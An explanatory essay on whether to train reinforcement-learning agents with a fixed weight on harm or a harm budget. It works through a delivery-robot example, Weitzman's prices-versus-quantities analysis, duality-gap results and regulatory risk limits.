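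A penalty that applies from the first unit may reduce performance only slightly. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to finish tasks within a stated budget of steps, tokens or tool calls. One reward penalised every unit used. On average, its rate of success within the budget was 3.75 percentage points below that of the best method at each budget. The most consistent method, which penalised only use beyond the budget, was 2.92 points below. Penalising use from the start therefore didn't help, but the difference was less than one point. However, the penalty was for using computing resources, not for causing harm, and the comparison gives no credit for unused resources, where a penalty from the first unit should have its advantage.

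### One price for two sites

If the robot has a harm budget of 2 at each site, it takes the fast route one trip in three at both, earning a reward of 8 at the first and 9.8 at the second. The budget implies a weight on harm of 1 at the first site and 0.1 at the second, so the robot gives up ten times as much reward to avoid a unit of harm at the first site.

Because of that difference, total reward can rise without any change in total harm. Allowing one more unit of harm at the first site adds 1 to the reward there, and avoiding one more unit at the second site reduces the reward there by 0.1, for a net gain of 0.9.

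| | First site: reward, harm | Second site: reward, harm | Total reward | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 2 at each site | 8, 2 | 9.8, 2 | 17.8 | 4 |
| Common price of 1 | 9, 3 | 9.7, 1 | 18.7 | 4 |

A standard economic argument for taxing pollution is that if every factory pays the same tax per tonne, the factories that can cut emissions cheaply cut the most. Applied to a learning agent, the same argument favours using one weight on harm everywhere over setting a separate budget for each place.

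In this example, a weight of exactly 1 makes the two routes at the first site equally good, so the robot causes 3 units of harm there only if something makes it take the fast route on two trips out of three. With a weight of 0.9, it would always take the fast route there, and total harm would be 5. With a weight of 1.1, it would take the slow route at both sites, and total harm would be 2. The reliable way to reach the second row of the table is to set a single budget of 4 for both sites combined, which leads training to a multiplier of 1 for both. The argument is therefore against separate budgets, and a designer who accepts it can still use a shared one.

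A designer might still have a good reason to reject a common weight for both sites. It leaves bystanders at the first site with 3 units of harm and those at the second with 1, whereas equal budgets protect both groups equally. The extra 0.9 goes to the delivery company. People at the first site could fairly complain that they put up with more harm because protecting them would reduce the company's gain more. Lamb and colleagues warn of the same problem with computing budgets. If training pools the limits, an agent can exceed the tight ones and compensate by staying well under the generous ones. They therefore gave each budget its own limit.

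How much this matters depends on the harm and on who bears it. The trade seems fine if the same people use both pavements and the harm is having to step aside, but it is much harder to defend if the harm is injury to different people.

Supporters of weights can also build fairness into the quantity they weight. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues allow a separate caring coefficient for each person, and they suggest rewarding the agent according to how the worst-off person fares. In their doll experiment, an agent trained with a worst-case version of the reward left the doll where the longest walk any player had to make was as short as possible. But a designer who raises the weight for people at the first site gives up the common weight, and with it the gain of 0.9.

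### When a price beats a cap

In the two-site example, the designer knew what each route earned. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the classic analysis of the choice without such knowledge. It compares two ways for a planner to control a firm: ordering a fixed quantity, or announcing a price and letting the firm decide how much to produce. With perfect information and well-behaved costs and benefits, either method can produce the same result. The results differ when the planner has to commit before knowing the firm's costs.

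The choice between setting a price for a firm and ordering a quantity from it applies to a learning agent by analogy. The agent takes the place of the firm, and the good it produces is avoided harm. A fixed weight corresponds to the price, and a harm budget to the ordered quantity. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes a related comparison, though it concerns regulating companies to slow AI development rather than training an agent. A ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe fixes the risk and lets the delay vary, while a rule on how companies divide their computing power fixes the dates and lets the risk vary.

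Let $B(q)$ be the benefit of avoiding $q$ units of harm and $C(q)$ the cost in task reward. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the price over the quantity, for small uncertainties, is

$$
\Delta\approx\frac{\sigma^2B''}{2C''^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2C''} .
$$

- $\sigma^2$ is the planner's uncertainty about marginal cost, which is the cost of avoiding one more unit of harm. It is the average squared error in the planner's estimate.
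- $C''$ is how fast the marginal cost rises as the agent avoids more harm. Weitzman assumes that it is positive.
- $B''$ is how fast the marginal benefit changes. It is negative if each further unit avoided is worth less than the one before, and zero if every unit is worth the same.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose marginal cost turns out higher than expected by an amount $a$. Under a fixed quantity, the firm still avoids the same amount of harm. Under a price, it avoids $a/C''$ less, which brings its marginal cost back to the price. When costs turn out low, it avoids more. Shifting effort to times when marginal cost is low saves $\sigma^2/(2C'')$ on average. But the amount of harm avoided now varies, and if $B''$ is negative, the benefit lost when the firm avoids less harm is greater than the benefit gained when it avoids more. The average loss is the term containing $B''$.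 The price is better when $C''$ is larger than the size of $B''$, and the quantity is better when it is smaller. The size of $\sigma^2$ affects how much the choice matters but not which option is better.

If each additional unit of harm is about as bad as the last, $B''$ is close to zero and the price works better than the cap. In that case, Weitzman writes, "it would be foolish to name quantities". If harm rises steeply past some point, $B''$ is strongly negative there and the cap works better. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming.

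The robot example shows the same pattern. Suppose the designer has to choose a weight or a budget for the first site before knowing whether the robot will carry ordinary parcels or hot food, which are equally likely. The fast route earns 10 with parcels and 16 with hot food, while the slow route earns 7 with either. The score is the task reward minus the value of the harm. In the proportional case, each unit of harm counts for 1.5. In the steep case, units beyond an average of 2 per trip count for 10 instead, perhaps because people start to abandon the pavement.

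| Rule chosen in advance | Average score, proportional harm | Average score, steep harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1.5 | 7.75 | −0.75 |
| Weight above 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Budget of 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Budget of 4 | 7 | −10 |

With a weight of 1.5, the robot takes the slow route with parcels and the fast route with hot food. If harm is proportional, this is the right choice for each cargo, and no single budget scores above 7. If harm is steep, the fast trips with hot food do severe harm. Apart from exact ties, a fixed weight then scores at most 5.5, by keeping the robot on the slow route whatever it carries, and a budget of 2 scores higher.

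Several features of learning agents push towards the cap. Where marginal cost is nearly flat, Weitzman points out, the smallest mistake in the price produces far too much or far too little. The robot's marginal cost is completely flat between its two routes, which is why its harm jumps from 4 units to 1 as the weight passes the implied price. *Green SARC* (2026) found such a jump in a system for controlling what AI agents spend. As the penalty weight changed, the system went from accepting only cheap work to accepting everything and going over budget every time, and no weight in between kept spending near the budget. Weitzman's own impression was that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities. (Such jumps do no damage if harm really is proportional and the weight is right, as the score of 7.75 shows.)

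Weitzman's formula leaves out uncertainty about benefits because it affects a cap and a fixed weight equally when it is unrelated to uncertainty about costs. If avoiding harm is hardest just when it is most valuable, the case for a cap is stronger. That could easily happen on a pavement at rush hour, when detours take longest and there are the most people to bump into.

Prices perform better relative to quantities as the number of independent producers grows. In Weitzman's simplest version, with $n$ similar producers whose costs vary independently, the term containing $B''$ is divided by $n$, because high costs in one place tend to offset low costs in another. A company with robots at fifty sites would therefore seem to have a good case for a common weight. But the result assumes that harm avoided at one site can make up for harm done at another, which the people harmed would deny. *Prices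 versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) studies pollution that crosses borders and finds that each jurisdiction can still use the original test to choose its instrument, provided that the jurisdictions' uncertainties are independent.

The analogy is loose in two ways. Weitzman assumes that the firm delivers exactly the quantity ordered, but an agent trained under a budget may miss it. He also assumes that the planner cannot change the choice for some time, and notes that comparing prices with quantities is pointless if the planner can revise the choice continually. A designer who retrains the robot every week is closer to continual revision than a government setting a pollution tax is.

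A price on harm need not be a single number. Kang (2026), also titled *Prices vs. Quantities*, lets a regulator charge any amount for each level of consumption, and cites an earlier result that sufficiently flexible prices can beat caps. Kang's regulator knows the average harm per unit but not who causes most of it, and wants the best result in the worst case. For a harmful good, the best policy is then a ceiling on consumption. Kang explains why using vaccination, a good that benefits others. A subsidy may achieve almost nothing if the people who still decline are those whose vaccination would help others most. Likewise, a weight on harm would fail if the trips that gained most from the fast route were also those where each recorded unit of harm did the most damage. A uniform tax can be best once the regulator knows how damage and demand are related. The economics therefore supports a fixed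 weight under particular conditions, mainly that harm is proportional and that there is a good estimate of what a unit of it is worth.

### A cap with a small permanent weight

A budget puts no penalty on harm below the limit. Supporters can reply that safety requirements saturate, as Ray and colleagues hold, so reducing harm further has no value. Yet when Ray and colleagues compare agents, they count all harm, including harm below the limit, on the grounds that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events. If two agents meet the limit and earn the same reward, they rank higher the one that caused less harm during training. The constrained objective would give the same score to two finished policies that differed only in how much harm they caused below the limit.

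The better reply is to keep the budget and add a permanent weight $w$:

$$
\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)-w\,J_C(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d .
$$

The total weight on harm is then $w+\lambda$, which can rise as far as the budget requires but never falls below $w$. The only change needed in a primal-dual method is a small one, setting the lower limit on the total weight to $w$ instead of zero.

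With a permanent weight of $w=0.2$ and a budget of 5, the robot at the second site takes the slow route and causes 1 unit of harm instead of 4. At the first site, with a budget of 2, the multiplier settles at 0.8 instead of 1, so the total weight is still 1 and the robot behaves as before. If both sites have a budget of 2, the permanent weight lowers total harm from 4 to 3 and total reward from 17.8 to 17.7. When the cargo is unknown, combining a budget of 2 with a permanent weight of 1.5 scores 6.25 in the steep case, better than either a weight or a budget alone. The combination also scores 6.25 in the proportional case, but the weight alone scores 7.75 there, so the cap lowers the score if it turns out to be unnecessary.

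Of the three arguments for a fixed weight, the one about unpenalised harm below the limit holds up best, because it is conceded in this reply. If such harm matters at all, an agent should have some reason to avoid it, and a budget alone doesn't provide one. The two-site argument depends on treating bystanders as interchangeable, and a pooled budget solves the problem it raises anyway. Weitzman's argument supports either a weight or a budget, depending on the shape of the harm curve.

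Economists have long studied ways to combine prices with limits on quantity, and Kang cites a 1976 example by Roberts and Spence. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes a similar combination for the permissions of AI agents. An agent can ask for more authority than it normally has, at a cost that grows with the power of that authority and becomes infinite at a ceiling. The cost is deducted from a budget that refills over time, and the agent sees the cost of each action while it plans.

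Another way to avoid leaving harm within the budget unpenalised is for the designer to set a minimum level of task performance and have the agent minimise harm. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) did this for simulated robots that had to move at a target speed while using as little power as possible. Compared with the best fixed penalty on power, the constrained version used less power in all but one of the conditions tested, with little overshoot of the target speed. At the second site, a robot required to earn at least 9.5 per trip would always take the slow route. But it would have no reason to earn more than its target, even when it could do so with almost no extra harm.

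With a permanent weight, the designer again has to choose a number, but the choice matters less because a poor one doesn't raise the amount of harm that the budget allows. Any weight above 0.1 and below 1 gives the same behaviour at both sites when each has a budget of 2. If the weight is too low, the robot will miss some ways of sparing people that would take little extra time, and if it is too high, the robot will be slower than it needs to be.

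## Whether some fixed weight would give the same behaviour

The arguments for budgets and for weights both assume that the choice between them matters. It often does matter for what the robot will do, although a budget and its matching weight are equivalent in how much reward the robot can earn for a given amount of harm. For example, the right multiplier for the delivery robot under a budget of 2 is 1, but a designer who fixed the weight at 1 from the start might not get the same behaviour.

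### Every budget has a matching price

The case for equivalence starts by describing a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each state. With discounting, that share is

$$
\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a),
$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Researchers call $\rho$ the occupancy measure. If $r(s,a)$ is the task reward and $c(s,a)$ the harm cost, the expected return and the expected harm are both weighted sums of the shares:

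$$
J_R=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_C=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a).
$$

Not every set of shares is possible, because an agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. For every state $s$,

$$
\sum_a\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),
$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$ and $P(s\mid s',a')$ is the probability that action $a'$ leads from $s'$ to $s$. Any non-negative shares that meet these conditions come from some policy, namely the one that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s,a)/\sum_b\rho(s,b)$. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post that draws on Altman's textbook, goes through the proof. Everything in the problem is now linear, including the budget, which only adds the condition $J_C\le d$. A CMDP is therefore a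 linear program, the standard problem of maximising a linear function under linear limits.

The reward-harm frontier must then be concave, which means that it never dips below a straight line between two of its points. To see why, average the shares of any two policies. The averages still meet the linear conditions, so some policy has them, and its reward and harm are the averages of the original two. (An agent can get the same result by tossing a coin at the start of each run and following one of the two policies throughout. Averaging the action probabilities state by state generally gives something else.)

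At any point on a concave frontier, one can draw a straight line that touches the frontier there and lies on or above it everywhere else. The slope of that line is the matching price. The formal version uses the dual function,

$$
D(\lambda)=\max_\pi\,\big[J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big].
$$

For any $\lambda\ge0$, $D(\lambda)$ is at least the reward of the best policy within the budget, because that policy is one of the candidates and its penalty term cannot be positive. The smallest value of $D$ is therefore an upper bound on what the agent can earn within the budget, and the distance between the bound and the truth is the duality gap. For the robot with a budget of 2,

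$$
D(\lambda)=\max(10-2\lambda,\;7+\lambda),
$$

which is smallest at $\lambda=1$, where it equals 8. The best policy within the budget also earns 8, so the gap is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds for discounted CMDPs in general, even with continuous states and actions. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded, that some policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), and that the agent can use any policy, including random ones. Under these assumptions, they write, weights and limits "trace the same Pareto front", the set of best available trade-offs.

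In practice the agent is limited to the policies that its neural network can represent. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of $\varepsilon$ in every state, the resulting loss is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is small when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, but $\gamma=0.99$ multiplies the error by 100. In their simulation, an agent had to reach a goal while staying off an unsafe bridge with 99% probability, and the gap grew as they made it treat larger blocks of squares as a single state. They also acknowledge that most networks in use are not flexible enough for the theorem, because they output only an average action and sometimes a spread around it.

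### Ties at the matching price

A zero duality gap concerns the best attainable values and doesn't guarantee that an agent trained at the matching weight will stay within the budget. At a weight of 1, the robot's two routes and every mixture of them score the same. Taking the fast route one time in three is therefore optimal, but so is taking it every time, which causes twice the permitted harm. At any other weight, mixing the routes scores worse than always taking the better one, so no fixed weight gives the robot a reason to prefer the one-in-three policy.

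Szepesvári uses "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that training at the matching fixed weight is enough, and gives a general argument against it. An ordinary decision problem with a single reward always has a best policy that doesn't randomise. If training at the matching weight were enough, some policy that doesn't randomise would therefore solve every CMDP, yet the best policy within a budget often has to randomise. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob will start playing paper, so she should randomise too, because only then can Bob gain nothing by changing. Likewise, the right policy for a CMDP does best at the current multiplier and would also leave the multiplier unchanged.

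The mismatch may affect only a small part of the agent's behaviour. Szepesvári reports a result from Altman's book that a finite CMDP with $n$ limits always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most $n$ states. With one harm budget, then, a policy trained at the matching weight could agree with the budgeted policy in every state but one. How much that matters depends on the state. The delivery robot makes only one decision, and getting it wrong doubles the harm.

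Under a budget, the robot's choices in one place can also depend on what it does elsewhere. Suppose half of its trips run along an empty street where it harms nobody, and the budget of 2 is an average over all its trips. The trips through the crowded area may then cause 4 units of harm each, so the robot takes the fast route there every time. If the empty street closes, it has to go back to taking the fast route on one trip in three. Under a fixed weight, it would choose the same route in the crowded area whether or not it also worked on the empty street. Szepesvári gives a two-state example of the same effect, in which no single policy is best for every mix of starting states, whereas ordinary decision problems always have such a policy.

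### A patrol that no weights can produce

With several requirements, the ties can become so extensive that the right weights carry no information at all. The four researchers who proved the zero-gap theorem found such a case two years later. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe an agent that patrols two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, from a base, $R_0$. From the base it must go to one of the regions. From a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. (These are minimum requirements instead of caps, but the mathematics is the same with the signs reversed.)

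The solution is for the agent to choose between its two options with equal probability at every step, so that it spends a third of its time in each place. If weights replace the requirements, the agent earns 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in $R_2$.

| Weights | Best behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| both below 1 | alternate between the base and the region with the higher weight | half the time at the base, one region neglected |
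| $\lambda_1$ above 1 and above $\lambda_2$ | stay in $R_1$ | $R_2$ neglected |
| $\lambda_2$ above 1 and above $\lambda_1$ | stay in $R_2$ | $R_1$ neglected |
| both exactly 1 | anything | every policy earns the same |

The optimal multipliers are 1 and 1. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the policies that solve a constrained problem are always among those that tie at the optimal multipliers, but here every policy ties, so the theorem narrows nothing down. They conclude that methods based on adjusting the multipliers do not, in general, converge to an optimal policy. (The same ties help to explain why multipliers swing up and down during training.)

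They also prove that if the agent keeps acting while the multipliers keep adjusting, its long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1, and its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the dual step size. This guarantee covers the whole sequence of actions, so a designer who stops the process and keeps the current policy may end up with one that is far from optimal.

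Their remedy is therefore to keep adjusting the multipliers after training. During training, the agent observes the multipliers along with the state of the world and learns the best behaviour for many multiplier values. In deployment, the multipliers start at zero, and the usual update keeps adjusting them while the agent works. In the patrol example, the agent switches between always leaving $R_1$ and always staying there. Neither policy is right by itself, but the agent spends a third of its time in the region on average. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square area, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

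If the delivery robot uses this remedy with a dual step size of 0.1 and updates the multiplier after every trip, the multiplier again reaches 1 after five fast trips. From then on, a fast trip adds 0.2 to the multiplier and a slow trip subtracts 0.1, so the robot repeats a cycle of one fast trip and two slow ones, with an average harm of 2. It never makes up for the 10 units of excess harm from the first five trips, but over 1,000 trips this excess adds only 0.01 to the average.

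The multiplier acts as a memory, since it rises and falls with the total harm above the budget so far. Memory can also replace randomness. An agent that repeats the sequence $R_0,R_1,R_1,R_0,R_2,R_2$ solves the patrol problem exactly, but it has to remember where it has been. The drawbacks of the remedy are that the robot must keep measuring harm after deployment and that, on any particular day, it follows a rule that either breaks the budget or is slower than the budget requires.

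### Agents that cannot mix

The zero-gap theorem depends on being able to average two policies. Without averaging, even the optimal values can differ. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example in which a learner picks a number $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. Here $\cos x$ can represent the loss on the task and $\sin x$ the harm. With a limit of 0.5, the best choice is $x=\pi/6$, where the loss is about 0.87 and the Lagrange multiplier is about 0.58.

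Under a fixed weight $w$, the learner minimises $\cos x+w\sin x$ instead. This function rises and then falls on the interval, so its minimum is at one of the ends. With any weight below 1, the learner picks $x=\pi/2$, which has no loss but twice the permitted harm. With any weight above 1, it picks $x=0$, which has no harm but the largest possible loss. If the weight is set to the correct multiplier, 0.58, the learner still picks $x=\pi/2$, because the constrained solution is where the weighted objective is highest.

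If the learner could spend half its time at each end, its average loss and average harm would both be 0.5, compared with a loss of 0.87 for the best single choice. The difference of 0.37 is the duality gap. The failure therefore occurs only when the learner can't mix the two ends.

The robot has the same problem if it gets a third route, with a reward of 7.5 and 2 units of harm, and must pick one route and always take it. Under a budget of 2, it should take the new route. Under a fixed weight $w$, the new route beats the fast one only when $w$ is above 1.25 and the slow one only when $w$ is below 0.5, so no fixed weight makes the robot take it.

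Designers have reasons to forbid mixing. Szepesvári remarks that it is hard to get people to accept randomness in applications such as autonomous driving, where it raises questions of accountability and explanation. A limit on the harm of each trip, rather than on the average, would also stop the robot from mixing in the fast route. But budgets are then difficult to use too. Without randomness, finding out whether any policy meets two or more limits is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known. An ordinary learned multiplier also fails on the cosine problem, although Ramirez and colleagues found the constrained solution at every limit they tried by damping the multiplier's updates.

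### Whether a budget expresses a coherent preference

If no fixed weight reproduces a budget's behaviour, the budget is not necessarily at fault. Szepesvári's post concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints. This hypothesis, a conjecture by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) likewise shows that a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and not on time, cannot express all the goals in a broad class that includes CMDPs.

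In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask what conditions a preference must meet for a reward to express it. The preferences they consider are between gambles over the agent's possible histories. A reward of the usual kind can express such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical axioms of rational choice, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over through time. A preference based on a budget for expected harm can violate two of the four classical axioms.

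One is independence, which requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble between A and some third thing to the same gamble with B in place of A. Under a budget of 2, the designer prefers always taking the slow route to always taking the fast one, which exceeds the budget. If each option instead gets a one in three chance, with the slow route taken otherwise, the first gamble still takes the slow route every time and earns 7. The second takes the fast route one time in three, stays within the budget and earns 8. The designer therefore prefers the second gamble, which is the robot's best policy, and this preference violates independence.

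The other is continuity, which requires a break-even point between a better and a worse option. Start with the one-in-three policy, which uses up the whole budget. Adding any chance of an extra fast trip, however small, puts it over the limit and makes it worse than the slow route, while with no such chance it is better. At no point in between is the designer indifferent. (Bowling and colleagues have their own example of this, but in the published version of *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* it treats one history as breaking the limit when the accompanying pay-offs put it within the limit. The robot's case doesn't have that problem.)

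A defender of budgets can reject the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can encode only goals whose parts can all be compared on a common scale, and some people would deny that injuries and delivery times can be. This explains why somebody might refuse to set a weight on harm. It is a weaker defence of the one-in-three policy, which lets the robot do more harm exactly when doing so earns enough reward.

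A better reply is that the budget is presumably meant to limit the harm that actually happens over the year, and a limit on expected harm doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the robot makes 300 trips a year, so that a budget of 2 per trip comes to 600 units. On 1 January it could choose one route at random for the whole year, with a one-third chance of the fast route, which would cause 1,200 units of harm, and a two-thirds chance of the slow route, which would cause 300. Expected harm is 600, so this policy satisfies the budget as well as one that spreads 100 fast trips evenly over the year. Hardly anyone who wanted to protect the people on the pavement would regard the two as equally good.

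A single fixed reward can express that. The robot keeps its task reward but loses 1.5 for each unit of harm beyond 600 in the year. Each of the first 100 fast trips then adds 3 to its reward without penalty, while each later one adds 3 and incurs a penalty of 4.5. The robot therefore makes exactly 100 fast trips, with no coin tosses, and averages a reward of 8. This preference satisfies the four classical axioms because it ranks options by the expected value of a number assigned to each full history. The robot's choices depend on its running total of harm, so the designer has to add that total to the state. Bowling and colleagues suggest the same kind of fix for risk-averse goals that depend on the past.

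Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, turn this idea into a learning algorithm. Their agent tracks its accumulated overrun, and at each step the change in a function of that overrun is subtracted from its reward. The function is zero while the agent is within its limit, then rises slowly at first and linearly later. The subtractions add up to the function's final value, so an agent that makes up for an early overrun recovers the reward it lost. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that over $T$ steps both the lost reward and the total overrun grow only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, so the averages per step shrink towards zero.

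A fixed weight can replace a budget if it applies only to harm beyond the limit and the agent can see how much harm it has done so far. The weight only has to exceed the one implied by the budget, though someone still has to choose the figure of 600.

### When the match is exact

An ordinary weight on all harm gives the same behaviour as a budget whenever only one policy is best under that weight and that policy uses exactly the whole budget. This can happen when the budget falls on a corner of the frontier. For example, a budget of 1 makes the robot take the slow route every time, and so does any weight above 1. The match is also exact where the frontier is a smooth curve. Suppose the robot has one route but can vary its speed, and going fast enough to cause $h$ units of harm earns it $4\sqrt{h}$. With a weight of $w$, it picks the speed at which $h=4/w^2$. A weight of 1 then gives the same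 behaviour as a budget of 4, and small errors in the weight change the harm only a little, since weights of 0.9 and 1.1 lead to about 4.9 and 3.3 units. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that when a single policy is best at the optimal multiplier, adjusting the multiplier leads to that policy and their remedy is unnecessary. They expect ties to be common, though, because constrained problems often require randomness.

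Even where a matching weight exists, the designer can't calculate it from the budget alone, because the weight changes with the rewards, as it did when the robot switched to hot food. In longer tasks, the weight also depends on how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, which the designer usually doesn't know.

The dual function $D(\lambda)$ is convex, so a search for the weight cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global, but each guess takes a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues point out that even checking whether any weight could work requires knowing the frontier near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first.

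## Whether a budget is easier to justify than a weight

A budget is easier to explain to the public than a weight. If one unit of harm is one person having to step aside, the delivery company can tell people that its robot makes two people step aside per trip on average, and they can judge that figure for themselves. A weight of 1 would mean nothing to them. But somebody will ask why the figure is 2. The company could point to an existing safety standard, the harm that human couriers do, or what would happen if nobody made the deliveries.

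### Where the number could come from

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published limits on the risk of death that an activity may impose on any one person. The limits are 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for the public. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as is reasonably practicable.

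The argument for the upper limit is that everybody has an unconditional right to some level of protection, so an activity whose risk exceeds the limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits. This is the best argument for a budget, because it doesn't depend on the robot's reward. A designer could convert the yearly limit into a budget for each meeting. If somebody passes the robot 500 times a year, a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows a 1 in 5 million chance of death at each meeting.

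For most purposes, though, that limit is far too loose. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE derived its upper limits for the activities that are hardest to control, and remarks that they "rarely bite". The limit for the public also covers risks that people bear "in the wider interest of society", which describes the risk from a power station better than the risk from faster parcel delivery. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues say that industry uses the document widely, and they are critical of the results.

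Most decisions therefore concern risks below the limit, where HSE uses a weight. In 2001, it valued preventing one death at about £1 million in cost-benefit analyses. At that rate, removing a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death is worth £100 a year for each person exposed. The law has traditionally favoured safety, so an operator can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that a taskforce wants to replace this test with one of simple proportion. In the UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), ministers promised a panel to review how the nuclear industry and its regulators interpret the whole framework.

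None of these numbers covers the harm of having to step aside. The rules for airborne chemicals at the time are a closer guide to such harms. If a substance did almost no damage below a certain level, HSE's advisers could set the limit there. For substances with no identifiable safe level, such as many that cause cancer, a committee set the limit by considering what good practice could achieve and what it would cost. So where harm has no threshold, setting the limit required the same weighing as choosing a fixed weight.

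Human couriers are a more direct comparison. A budget that matches their 2 units of harm per trip leaves people no worse off only if each robot trip replaces a courier trip, and people tend to order more when delivery is cheap. If 300 robot trips a day replace 100 courier trips, the daily harm rises from 200 units to 600 even though every robot stays within its budget. The comparison also assumes that 2 units is an acceptable level of harm, but it may only be the best that a person in a hurry can manage. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) treat the safety of human drivers as a first indication of how much risk to allow, and expect the public to demand much more of a machine.

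Comparing the robot with doing nothing gives a stricter answer. A robot that stays in the depot harms nobody, so the budget would be zero, and even the slow route would exceed it. Geisslinger and colleagues note that a vehicle which accepts no risk of collision can't go anywhere. A more generous comparison counts what people would do without the robot. If customers would otherwise drive to the shop and cause 3 units of harm on the way, a budget of 3 leaves the public as a whole no worse off. HSE reasons this way about electricity, which kills some people every year and saves many more. But the people who are safer because of quieter roads may not be the people the robots put at risk on the pavement.

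Limits in research papers usually have no such backing. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) set the budget for its Safety Gym tasks at the average harm done by an agent that ignored harm. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) allowed five unsafe steps in runs of up to 50. These limits are reasonable for comparing algorithms in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt, but an agent that stays within them has not met a standard that anyone has defended.

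### The implied-price test

Wherever the budget comes from, the designer can check it after training by looking at the Lagrange multiplier on the harm constraint. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in CMDPs this multiplier equals the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the budget is loosened. The designer can convert that rate into real units and ask whether anybody would defend accepting more harm for that much reward.

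Suppose a unit of the robot's reward is worth 10 pence. A budget of 2 implies a weight of 1 on harm, so the company gives up 10 pence for each person who doesn't have to step aside. That amount seems low but arguable, though nobody would defend it if a unit of harm were a bruise.

The budget's implied weight on harm changes when the designer tightens the budget or when the slow route's reward changes. In the table below, the fast route still earns 10 and causes 4 units of harm, and the slow route still causes 1. The robot can also refuse an order and stay in the depot, which earns nothing and causes no harm.

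| Harm budget | Slow route's reward | Best policy | Expected reward | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | fast route one time in three | 8 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 7 | fast route one time in six | 7.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7 | slow route for half the orders, refuse the rest | 3.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 9.4 | fast route one time in three | 9.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | fast route one time in three | 6 | 2 |

Tightening the budget from 2 to 1.5 leaves the price at 10 pence per person. Below 1, the robot has to start refusing orders and the price jumps to 70 pence, which is a lot to pay to spare someone a step to the side. At exactly 1, loosening the budget slightly would gain 1 unit of reward per unit of harm added, while tightening it slightly would lose 7 per unit of harm avoided. Any multiplier between 1 and 7 is therefore correct at that point, so the designer should check the price of both loosening and tightening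 the budget.

The last two rows have the same budget as the first, and the people on the pavement get the same protection. Although the specification hasn't changed, the price is 2 pence per person when the slow route is nearly as good as the fast one and 20 pence when roadworks make the slow route much worse. A budget still implies an exchange rate, but the designer doesn't see it until training is over and may never check it.

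A low price is stronger evidence against the budget than a high one. If the company could spare people for 2 pence each and doesn't, the budget is too loose, whatever standard it came from. A high price is harder to interpret, because someone who regards protection as a right, as HSE does at its upper limit, can accept almost any price, but someone who regards stepping aside as a nuisance would loosen the budget.

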